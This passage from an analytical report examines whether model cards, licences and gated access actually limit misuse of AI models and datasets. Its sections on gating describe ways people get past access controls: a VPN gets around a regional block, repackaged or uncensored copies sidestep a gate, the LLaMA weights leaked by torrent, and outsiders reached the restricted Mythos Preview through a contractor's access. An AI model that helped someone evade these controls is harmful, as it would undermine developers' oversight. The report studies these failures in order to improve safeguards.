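Even a clear rise in downloads would be little evidence about safety. If a children's hospital reads the warning about under-18s on the invented hospital model's card and chooses something else, the card has worked, but the model has one download fewer. A clearer card might also attract people who would misuse the model and had not previously understood what it could do. Downloads could therefore rise whether use becomes safer, becomes riskier or stays the same. Many downloads also come from scripts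 that fetch the same files repeatedly, without anyone reading the page.

### Long cards and popular models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, have much more data on the link between cards and popularity, but they did not run an experiment. They started with 2.67 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026 and dropped recent uploads, small repositories and models with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%. When they ranked models by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. Card length was also the most useful of the features they used to predict popularity.

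The groups still overlapped a great deal. Wu and colleagues rate the difference in length as a small effect. A randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one roughly 65% of the time. They make no causal claim. A long card may help people find and use a model, but developers also have more reason to write one if their model is already popular.

These results give developers a selfish reason to write more, though not necessarily about risk. Popular cards had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. Wu and colleagues checked for a section on limitations only in a sample of 18 popular cards, which they reviewed by hand. Of these, 12 had something on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse.

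Users don't seem to ask for such sections much either. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 widely discussed models on Hugging Face. Documentation and tutorials, including example code, came up 72 times, while bias and content moderation came up four times. Forums attract people who are stuck, so these counts would miss a user who heeded a warning without posting about it. Still, a developer who wrote only what users asked for would write good instructions but very little about harm.

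None of these studies measures whether a card prevented an error or a misuse. To test the effect on errors directly, researchers could ask developers to pick a model for a specific job, show only half of them cards that state the models' limits, and count how many in each group chose an unsuitable model. Deliberate misuse would be harder to study, but there is less reason to expect a card to stop it.

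### Prompting developers while they work

Developers write most model cards after the model is finished, when they have other things to do. Bhat and colleagues tried to get developers to think about the card earlier with a tool called DocML, which adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to write and run code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, with an explanation of what belongs in each and links to good examples. It also flags empty sections before the developer exports the card.

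They tested it on 16 people who had built and shared models before, and gave the tool to eight of them at random. Everyone received the code for two models and a poor, incomplete card. Participants then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose one of the models and improved its card. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card to match.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the fact that the model used race as an input, while none of the other eight did. This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, chance would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

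DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the original card and the code, so each group could have made 24 corrections in total. The group with the tool made nine and the group without it made ten. Prompts may lead developers to cover more subjects, but someone still has to check what they write.

Bhat and colleagues concede that a laboratory is a poor place to test nudging, because they had just told both groups about model cards. Developers get no such reminder in ordinary work, so the panel might make a bigger difference there. But they might also learn to ignore it. Finding out would take months of observing real teams.

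### Whether stated limits survive reuse

People often use a model that someone else has adapted, and a warning on the original model's card helps them only if they see it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced which models were adapted from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. By then 67% of models had a card, up from 43% in 2022. But an adapted model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of adapted models had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated.

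Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length but did not check which passages disappeared. Some of the lost text was surely irrelevant to the new model, and a short card may link to the original. But a user who reads only the derivative's page will see less, and a bare archive copy may have no card at all. BigCode's licence requires a modified model to have a card at least as good as the original's, whereas developers usually shorten the card.

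Licences are easier to trace because uploaders declare them in a standard field. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* reports that 12.1% of Hugging Face models have RAIL licences and 61.5% have ordinary open-source licences. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones or towards "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition.

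The 15% rate of change covers all licences, and most declared licences were permissive to begin with, so it does not measure how often restrictive licences are kept.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences one step further, into finished software. They searched GitHub for code that loads popular Hugging Face models and found 136,375 projects using about 7,000 models. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Where the model's licence belonged to the category that includes behavioural-use licences, the application's licence belonged to the same category in only 0.4% of links.

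Restrictions on commercial use also tended to disappear downstream. When a dataset had a non-commercial licence, 20.7% of its links to models led to a model with the same kind of licence. For links from non-commercially licensed models to applications, the figure was 6.7%.

Jewitt and colleagues describe this as systemic non-compliance, but some of the links may be lawful. A programmer can put an MIT licence on their own code while the model remains under its original terms, as long as the project includes those terms where the model's licence requires it. Many projects also contain no weights, only an instruction to download them from Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether they distribute the model at all. The 0.4% figure is better evidence that restrictions become invisible to users than that nearly everyone breaks them, because Jewitt and colleagues scanned the projects' licence and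 notice files, where a user would look, and rarely found the model's restrictions there.

Much of this looks like carelessness that software could catch. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares the licences along a chain and suggests one that satisfies them all. It found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Hugging Face could run a similar check at upload, since many derivatives already name their parent and their licence in the page's metadata. The check would miss models whose uploaders don't name the parent, and it wouldn't cover the applications, whose code is on GitHub.

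## How does gated access work, and how common is it?

Gated access requires users to complete a step before they can download the files, whereas they can ignore a model card or licence. Models on Hugging Face are ungated by default. An owner who turns on gating can require either a single click or a form and the owner's approval, which can take several days.

### One request on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how users request access, and its *Gated datasets* describes the same process for data. A user who wants a gated model must log in and open its page in a browser, because Hugging Face doesn't accept access requests from scripts. The page displays the owner's terms above a button. Clicking the button shares the user's username and email address with the owner. Owners can also ask for other details, such as the user's employer, country or intended use, and add checkboxes,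 such as one for promising not to use the model commercially.

Under automatic approval, the default setting, the user can download the files immediately after requesting access. Under manual approval, Hugging Face adds the request to a pending list and emails the owner, either straight away or once a day. If the owner accepts, the user can download the files in the browser or with a script that supplies an access token from the user's account.

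The owner can see who is pending, accepted or rejected, and can download a report with each person's username, profile name, email address, status and time of request. Users choose their own profile names, and the process does not include checking them against an identity document. Owners can also block visitors from the European Union, for instance if the licence prohibits distribution there. Hugging Face uses IP addresses to locate visitors, so a user can get around the block with a virtual private network.

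"Manual" approval can be automated with a program that accepts or rejects users by whatever rule the owner chooses. Some owners require users to apply on the owner's website, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2. A script can then pass the owner's decisions to Hugging Face. Other owners approve anyone who has paid.

An owner can withdraw access at any time and without notice, even from users who got it automatically. Rejected users cannot apply again. An October 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Gated models* adds an option called a reset, which cancels the decision and asks the user to agree to the terms and apply again. This would be useful to an owner who has changed the terms.

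Revoking a user's access stops their account from downloading the files again, or any later versions on that page. It doesn't delete the copy the user already has, or retrieve copies they have shared or models they have built from it. The owner can still email the user if the address they gave was genuine.

### What each kind of gate can do

Gates differ mainly in what they ask for and whether anyone checks the answer. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

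| The gate asks for | Whom it may deter | What it helps trace | Whom it can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of terms | People who take a contract seriously | Nothing by itself | Nobody |
| Contact details | People unwilling to leave an address | An account, if the address is genuine | Almost nobody, since email accounts are free |
| Affiliation | People with no institution to name | An employer or university to contact | Outsiders, if the owner verifies the answer |
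| Stated purpose | People reluctant to lie in writing | A promise to compare with later conduct | People who admit to an unsuitable use, if someone reads the form |
| Verified identity | People who need to stay anonymous | A real person | Minors, and banned users who try to return |
| A case for a committee | People who cannot describe a credible project | The project and those responsible for it | Applicants with a weak case, but not a skilled liar |

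On Hugging Face, the first two always come together because every gate passes on the user's username and email address. The next two have little force when approval is automatic. A user who picks "Other" from a list of purposes gets the files as quickly as one who picks "Research", so even a long form creates a record without excluding anyone.

That record of who downloaded the model is also of limited use for tracing misuse. If a harmful image turns up online, the owner usually can't tell which of several thousand approved users made it. A short list of people with verified identities narrows the search much more.

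Committee review is common for sensitive research data but rare on model hubs, probably because it is slow and costs money. The nearest equivalent there is manual approval by the model's developers.

### Reviewing applicants by hand

Owners of medical models have more reason than most to read each access request. The Stanford Shah Lab hosts several such models and, according to its forum post *Gated Models*, requires applicants to give details such as valid ethics training. The lab rejects people whose forms contain errors.

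BTB3D, a model from 2025, illustrates what a reviewer might be trying to prevent. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Better Tokens for Better 3D*, developed it using chest CT scans from more than 21,000 patients. It can draft a radiology report from a scan or generate a realistic 3D scan from a written description. Hamamci and colleagues warn that people could use synthetic scans for fraud, including in insurance claims, and that the model might reproduce a real patient's identifiable anatomy even though the training data was anonymised.

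Approving each applicant would help more with fraud than with privacy. A reviewer can turn away someone with no medical or research reason to generate scans, but not someone who invents a convincing one. An honest hospital researcher could still generate a recognisable scan of a real patient by accident. To reduce that risk, the developers would have to test whether the model copies its training scans.

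Manual review can also turn away people it should admit. In *Reapply for database/model access after rejection*, a user on Hugging Face's forum blamed a rejection on failing to set an academic address as the account's primary email. After the user fixed this, the same administrator approved a request for another model, but the user couldn't find a way to reapply for the first. If the user was right about the cause, the administrator checked affiliation only by looking at the email address, a check any university student could pass.

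Rejected applicants may not learn what they did wrong either. The Stanford lab complained that Hugging Face's web page gave it nowhere to enter a reason, and that reasons it sent by script didn't appear to the applicant. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an independent developer posting as liangzi001 publicly asked Meta to reconsider after it refused access to its image-segmentation model without explanation. These two complaints don't show how often reviewers make mistakes. But honest applicants have few ways to appeal a refusal that a dishonest applicant could try to get around by opening another account.

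### How common gating is

Most downloads from Hugging Face involve no gate. The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used the platform's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The study covered the 200 most-downloaded models in each week, a total of 2,875 models and about half of all downloads, and trained annotators recorded whether each model was gated.

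| Share of downloads in the sample | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users must accept conditions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Users must accept conditions and share information | 0.0% | – | – | 1.2% |

Together, the two kinds of gate covered about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Meta's Llama models are the best-known gated models. Since Hugging Face always passes on a username and email address, the second row presumably covers gates that ask for more than that. Neither row separates automatic from manual approval, so the study doesn't show how many downloads a person approved.

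Longpre and colleagues' conclusion that gating is on the rise holds if 2025 is compared with all earlier years combined. The share for click-through gates was 1.2 times as high in 2025, and the share for gates that also collect information was 1.7 times as high. But click-through gating grew mostly before 2025, and its share then fell by more than a quarter. One possible reason for the fall is the success of DeepSeek and Qwen, whose Chinese developers together took 14% of downloads in the most recent year, though Longpre and colleagues don't test this explanation.

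Gates are also less common than the use restrictions they could draw attention to. In 2025, 9.7% of downloads were of models whose licence included an acceptable-use policy. Even if every gated model had such a licence, 6.1% of downloads would still have been of models with use restrictions that users did not have to accept before downloading.

The share of popular models with a gate may be higher than 3.6%, because these percentages are based on downloads, and gates reduce downloads by turning some people away. Some of those people may download a repackaged copy from an ungated page instead. The sample also leaves out less popular models, including the early research versions that Hugging Face says owners often gate.

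### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

A developer can use many of the same checks for a model that stays on its own computers. In that case, it can also correct a mistaken approval, because it can still monitor what approved users do and cut off their access.

OpenAI recently found a technical fault in its identity checks for a cybersecurity programme, so it removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their holders to apply again, according to its support site. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. A developer who found a similar fault in a download gate could only have stopped further downloads.

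Leading laboratories use this kind of access most visibly for cybersecurity, where the skills defenders use to find flaws also help attackers exploit them. Their ordinary services block or refuse many cybersecurity requests, no matter who makes them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was moving from limiting what its models would do towards verifying who was asking. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

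In April 2026, Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, access to an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in free usage. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, each of which had to meet security requirements.

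Since October, Project Glasswing's members have been moving into the top tier of a wider scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has Blue and Red tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; a description of the work; login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
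| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same kind of information, plus evidence of expertise, staff background checks and control of devices | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, in a review carried out with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
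| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; for individuals, also a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security work and its intended use | Fewer refusals on newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

For Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which the public can already use, approval only relaxes the blocks on security work. For Mythos 5.2, approval gives access to the model itself, which is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Individuals can now apply for the Defense tier, so a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription may get access to a successor to the model that Anthropic reserved for about 50 organisations in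 April.

Higher tiers require evidence that is harder to fake. For Red Team access, a security-testing firm must show one independent credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews.

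Other safeguards rely on organisations to attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Software enforces some of the rest. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its permitted number of users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key makes an individual's account harder to steal or to share with someone far away.

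Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion in every tier, and keeps its biology safeguards on. Neither company lets customers share access with their own clients without separate approval. An organisation that did so secretly would have to route their requests through its own account, where the developer might notice.

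A developer that hosts its model can monitor how it is used, but how much it would notice depends on what data it keeps. Some of the largest customers negotiate for less monitoring. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can use the programme internally with no retention. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak approval. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI to keep no data must set up an additional system, Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

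These programmes also give two companies considerable power over who can use the best tools to defend themselves, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out. Applicants can be refused for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A hospital's security team in an excluded country may need to fix the same flaws as one in the United States, but it has to look for them with a model that refuses more of its requests.

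## Does gating keep models from the people it is meant to exclude?

The best-known failure of a download gate involved LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with governments or civil society groups could apply, and Meta decided each case separately. Applicants gave Meta an email address and could download the files once the company had vetted them, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald.

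About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. The link spread quickly, and someone proposed adding it to Meta's own GitHub page, as CyberScoop reported. It isn't clear whether the 4chan user was an approved researcher.

Meta did not deny the leak. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also sent takedown requests. GitHub told one user that Meta considered a posted copy of the model a copyright infringement, and that user's page went offline. The requests could not remove the copies people were already sharing over BitTorrent.

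That June, US senators Hawley (2023) and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They feared fraud, malware and harassment, and noted that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Three months after the leak, the harms they described were still mostly hypothetical, and the actual uses they could point to were milder, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder.

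Six weeks after the letter, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Zuckerberg made the decision himself after hearing from people on both sides, according to Fortune (2024). Meta cited more than 100,000 requests for the first model as a sign of demand. It still required an application form, but users no longer had to be researchers, and the form now served mainly to make them accept the terms and to record who they were. It is hard to tell how much the leak contributed to this change, since Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had been arguing for openness all along.

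### One leak is enough

A download gate can fail because of a single approved user. Suppose a developer approves $n$ users, and each leaks the weights with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Approved users | Chance of a leak if $p$ = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
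| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% |

The last row roughly matches Meta's release of LLaMA, which went to 4,000 researchers outside the company, according to the New York Times (2023). With that many users, the chance of a leak would have stayed below 10% only if each user had less than about a 1 in 38,000 chance of leaking the model. Vetting based on an email address and an affiliation cannot select people that reliably.

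When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of leakers. A developer that halves $p$ through more careful vetting gains nothing if it admits twice as many people.

The values of $p$ are illustrative, because nobody knows the real one. The formula also assumes that copies leak independently, which is a simplification. If the main danger is a break-in at a university server that many users share, their copies will leak together, and the chance of at least one leak will be lower than the formula gives for the same average $p$. But $p$ probably rises with $n$, since a developer handling thousands of applications has less time for each. The formula also leaves out the developer's own staff and contractors, and it counts a copy passed to one friend the same as a public torrent.

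A developer could reduce leaks somewhat by putting a different hidden mark in each approved user's copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to the user who received it. Users who feared being identified would be less likely to share their copies. If this halved $p$ from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 users would fall from 63% to 39%. But a mark can't bring back a leaked file or prevent theft from a hacked computer. Users may also be able to remove the mark. Carter and Butchello (2026) warn in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that people who hold a full model can strip out built-in protections such as watermarks.

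Keeping the model on a server does more to keep outsiders out, because the developer can close a leak. Suppose 4,000 users each have a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider use their account, so that the developer should expect four leaks a year. If it closes each one within a month, the leaks would be open for a combined total of at most four months a year on average. If the same users had downloaded the weights, there would be about four leaked copies after one year and eight after two, and the developer could close none of them. The advantage of a server therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices leaks.

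### Copies that nobody had to leak

Approved users of many of today's gated models can post copies elsewhere without breaking the terms they agreed to. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) says that Meta's licence requires anyone who redistributes Llama 4 to include the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and keep an attribution notice. Its summary lists no requirement to gate the copy. On Hugging Face, each page's owner decides whether to gate it, so Meta's gate does not automatically apply to a copy on someone else's page.

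NousResearch's page *Meta Llama 3 8B*, for example, offers one of Meta's models under NousResearch's own account, with code for loading the files from there. NousResearch controls access to that page, so Meta's decision to reject an applicant has no effect on it.

Many people get models from intermediaries that repackage them. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads of models less than a year old. One of the ten most-downloaded models in that group was a compressed version of Llama 3.2. They didn't say whether its page had a gate, so the figures don't show how many people avoid a gate by using an intermediary.

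People who want a model without its safety training have even less reason to apply to the original developer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that Llama was the largest Western source of these altered models on Hugging Face, where other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. Someone looking for a Llama model that never refuses a request would go straight to one of these, so Meta's vetting of its own applicants, however strict, would not affect them.

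Developers can also refuse access to people who already have the model. In the forum thread *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, a user whom Meta had turned down without explanation said they already had the model in another format and were having trouble converting it. The refusal inconvenienced the user but did not keep the model from them. Suggestions in the thread included Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Unsloth, a company that repackages popular models.

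No one appears to have published the share of gated models that have an ungated copy. Hugging Face could get a minimum figure fairly easily by comparing the digital fingerprints of files on gated and ungated pages. This would find exact copies but miss models that someone had compressed or retrained.

### A breach of restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model. It kept the model on servers rather than offering the weights for download. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group of outsiders from a private Discord channel began using it on the day Anthropic announced the access programme.

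Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model, based on information hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

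Anthropic's choice of partners made no difference here, because the group got in through a contractor. Applying the leak formula to a programme like this would mean counting everyone who could reach the model, including staff at suppliers and cloud companies, which can be many people. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, also listed the model (Azure AI Foundry, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, 2026), and each additional route needs its own working access controls.

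The group had used the model continuously since its launch and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic's ability to revoke access was of little use for the first couple of weeks. But the damage was much more limited than in Meta's case, because only a few people could use Mythos Preview, and only until Anthropic shut them out. Anyone with the LLaMA torrent could keep the model and pass it on.

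### Biological models

Gates matter most for models that could do the most harm if leaked and have few other protections, such as biological AI models. These models predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological molecules, and researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines. A tool that predicts how a virus might escape immunity can help a vaccine designer prepare for new variants, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

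A chatbot can refuse a request that looks malicious, but most biological models turn one sequence or structure into another with no information about why the user wants the result. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that preventing misuse must depend mainly on external controls, such as limits on access.

Few developers have added any safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 1,196 AI models relevant to biology, most of them released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for 3.2%. It counted access restrictions, filtered training data and blocked outputs as safeguards. More than half of the protected models were general-purpose systems from leading laboratories, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without those, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. An earlier Epoch AI survey by Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer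 than 3% of more than 360 models, so there is little sign of progress.

These percentages need some care, partly because most biological models pose little risk. A program that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, needs no gate. Epoch AI also relied on published papers, read mostly by software, so it would have missed any safeguard that developers didn't write about.

RAND's work on the most capable tools is more worrying. The research organisation and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools for misuse potential. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 received the highest rating, red, and another 15 needed a closer look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apparently describing the same study, adds that 61.5% of the most concerning tools were fully open source, which would be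 eight of the 13.

Withholding the weights may not be enough to restrict access to a biological model. Only 23% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had open weights, but 46% had open training data and 28% had open training code. As Carter and Butchello point out, a competent user with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Many of these models are small compared with language models, so the computing power is often affordable.

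Some developers restrict the more capable version of a tool and release a weaker or more limited one. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API, and lets academic researchers download a smaller version that it trained without certain viral sequences. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, on its servers, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. This rule may serve Google DeepMind's commercial interests as much as biosecurity, and it is hard to tell from a university affiliation whether someone is dangerous.

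Carter and Butchello propose a more systematic approach, based on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Their paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sorts biological tools into four levels of risk. The checks on users depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user wants the full model or only API access.

| Risk level and example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
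|---|---|---|
| 1: Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | The same users, if they also have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4: Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if they also have a specific project that requires it | Identifiable users with a reason to need the tool |

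At level 2, a developer might check an institutional email address automatically. At level 3, it would confirm the user's identity by video call or government ID, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. At level 4, it would also ask for documents such as a grant award, and talk to someone else at the institution who knows about the project.

The scheme fits the leak calculation well. Few people will have a suitable project at level 4, which keeps $n$ small where a leak would be worst, while an API lets the developer admit more people without giving any of them the file. The API host can also watch for odd patterns, such as a very high number of queries. Carter and Butchello propose that licences forbid any further sharing of tools at levels 3 and 4, and suggest asking for a signature instead of a click. The sharing ban is stricter than the Llama licence, which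 permits redistribution.

The proposal is weakest on how to decide which level a tool belongs to. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established method exists for this and that many developers have nobody qualified to do it. Most of the models come from universities, where a doctoral student may be the only person maintaining one. The four levels also depend on developers being willing to classify their own work as risky, which would mean more work and fewer users.

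### What gates cost legitimate users

Meta received 100,000 requests for LLaMA and gave access to 4,000 researchers. The 96% who missed out are a poor estimate of the refusal rate, because some requests probably came from people who had no claim to be researchers, and Meta may have approved more applicants later. But Meta evidently got far more requests than it had planned for, and many honest applicants must have waited while other people got the model from the torrent without delay.

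Country rules exclude people regardless of their honesty or skill. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta's terms for the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text grant no rights to individuals living in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there. People in the EU may use products that other companies have built with the models, so a researcher in Lyon could use a chatbot based on Llama 4 but would have no licence to download the model and study its weights. The rule has no obvious connection with misuse, and a missing licence would hardly stop someone intent on breaking the law.

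Rules about affiliation are easier to defend but tend to favour people at rich institutions. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that common tests of legitimacy work against users at newer or poorer organisations, especially in the Global South. A careful scientist at a small institute may have no official email address, few publications and no colleague the reviewer has heard of. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than a program to judge doubtful cases. This would be fairer, but slower and more expensive.

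Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One interviewee said that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were working on. US government laboratories have the staff and computers to run access platforms, but another interviewee said that scientists in other countries may not trust these platforms or be able to use them.

Gating also burdens developers. Carter and Butchello describe a small organisation that had built a tool for testing whether DNA suppliers' security screening could be fooled. It wanted to share the tool with other researchers without making it public, and expected to spend staff time on every applicant and pay lawyers to handle data agreements and export rules. Developers who restrict a tool may also find it harder to publish, because many journals and funders require open data and code. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding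 against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises the broader worry that restrictions will slow science.

All of this evidence comes from interviews and complaints, so it identifies real problems but doesn't show how common they are. A hub or a large developer could publish the number of applications it received, the share it refused, the median wait, and how these figures differed by country and type of institution. Hugging Face already records most of this data.

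### Deterrence, time and a record

Defenders of gating can accept nearly everything above, because a gate that determined people get through may still keep out many others, as Commey's model suggests. It may also delay misuse and leave a record of who had access.

LLaMA offers mixed evidence on whether gating deters people. The gate probably did stop many curious people for a while, because downloading a torrent and running a large language model at home took some skill in March 2023. But within months, people who only wanted help with Tinder conversations were using the leaked model. Once somebody has made a convenient copy, casual users no longer have to get through the original access process.

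The time gained by gating varies widely. Meta's gate kept outsiders out for about a week. Anthropic still reserves its Mythos models for vetted users eight months after the first launch, although at least one unvetted group got in early. During that time, defenders have been able to use the models to look for and fix flaws that attackers might otherwise have found with them.

As in Commey's model, the value of a delay depends on how soon people can find a substitute. The NTIA recommended that the US government track how long it takes for capabilities in leading proprietary models to appear in open ones. For biological tools, the delay may be getting shorter. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and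 open-source software. Agents might also help users restore abilities that a developer had filtered out.

A download gate's records are a poor tool for tracing misuse, but they let outsiders hold the developer to account for its decisions. Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta how many people it had approved and how it chose them, which would have been pointless if anyone could download the model anonymously.

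Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse a model gate prevents or delays. Epoch AI counted safeguards but did not assess whether they worked. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees believed that a simple registration step would reduce risk without burdening users much, but this is only informed opinion.

Hugging Face could easily test part of this question by asking the owners of some ungated models to turn on a gate in randomly chosen weeks, then comparing how many visitors downloaded the files and how many went to a copy instead. This would measure the effect on users in general, most of whom are honest. The effect on misuse is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare how soon harmful derivatives of gated and ungated models appear, but developers are more likely to gate models they already consider dangerous, so a simple comparison could make gates look useless or even harmful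 even if they reduced misuse.

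## Do access controls work for datasets?

Unlike a leaked model, which does harm when someone uses it, a leaked dataset can harm the people it describes as soon as someone reads it. An employer who finds a job applicant's psychiatric diagnosis in a spreadsheet needs no technical skill to act on it. Removing names offers limited protection. Rocher and Morley point out in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that a record combining ordinary demographic and health details is often unique, so someone who knows a few facts about a person may be able to find the rest.

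Datasets are easier to share in part than models are, because a health dataset is still useful without its location column, while half of a model's weights are of little use. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds data on 500,000 volunteers, gives researchers who need locations either a one-kilometre grid square or a small census area. It never gives both to the same project, because combining them could pinpoint people who live near a boundary.

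The holder can also keep the data and only answer questions about them, but the answers can leak information too. Suppose one query shows that 12 people in a village have HIV, and another shows that 11 of them are under 90. Anyone who knows the village's only resident aged 90 or over can work out that person's HIV status. If the holder rounds both answers to the nearest five, both become 10, and subtracting one from the other no longer reveals it. In its guidance, UK Biobank asks researchers to round or suppress small numbers in their publications for this reason.

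### Vetting researchers before they see health data

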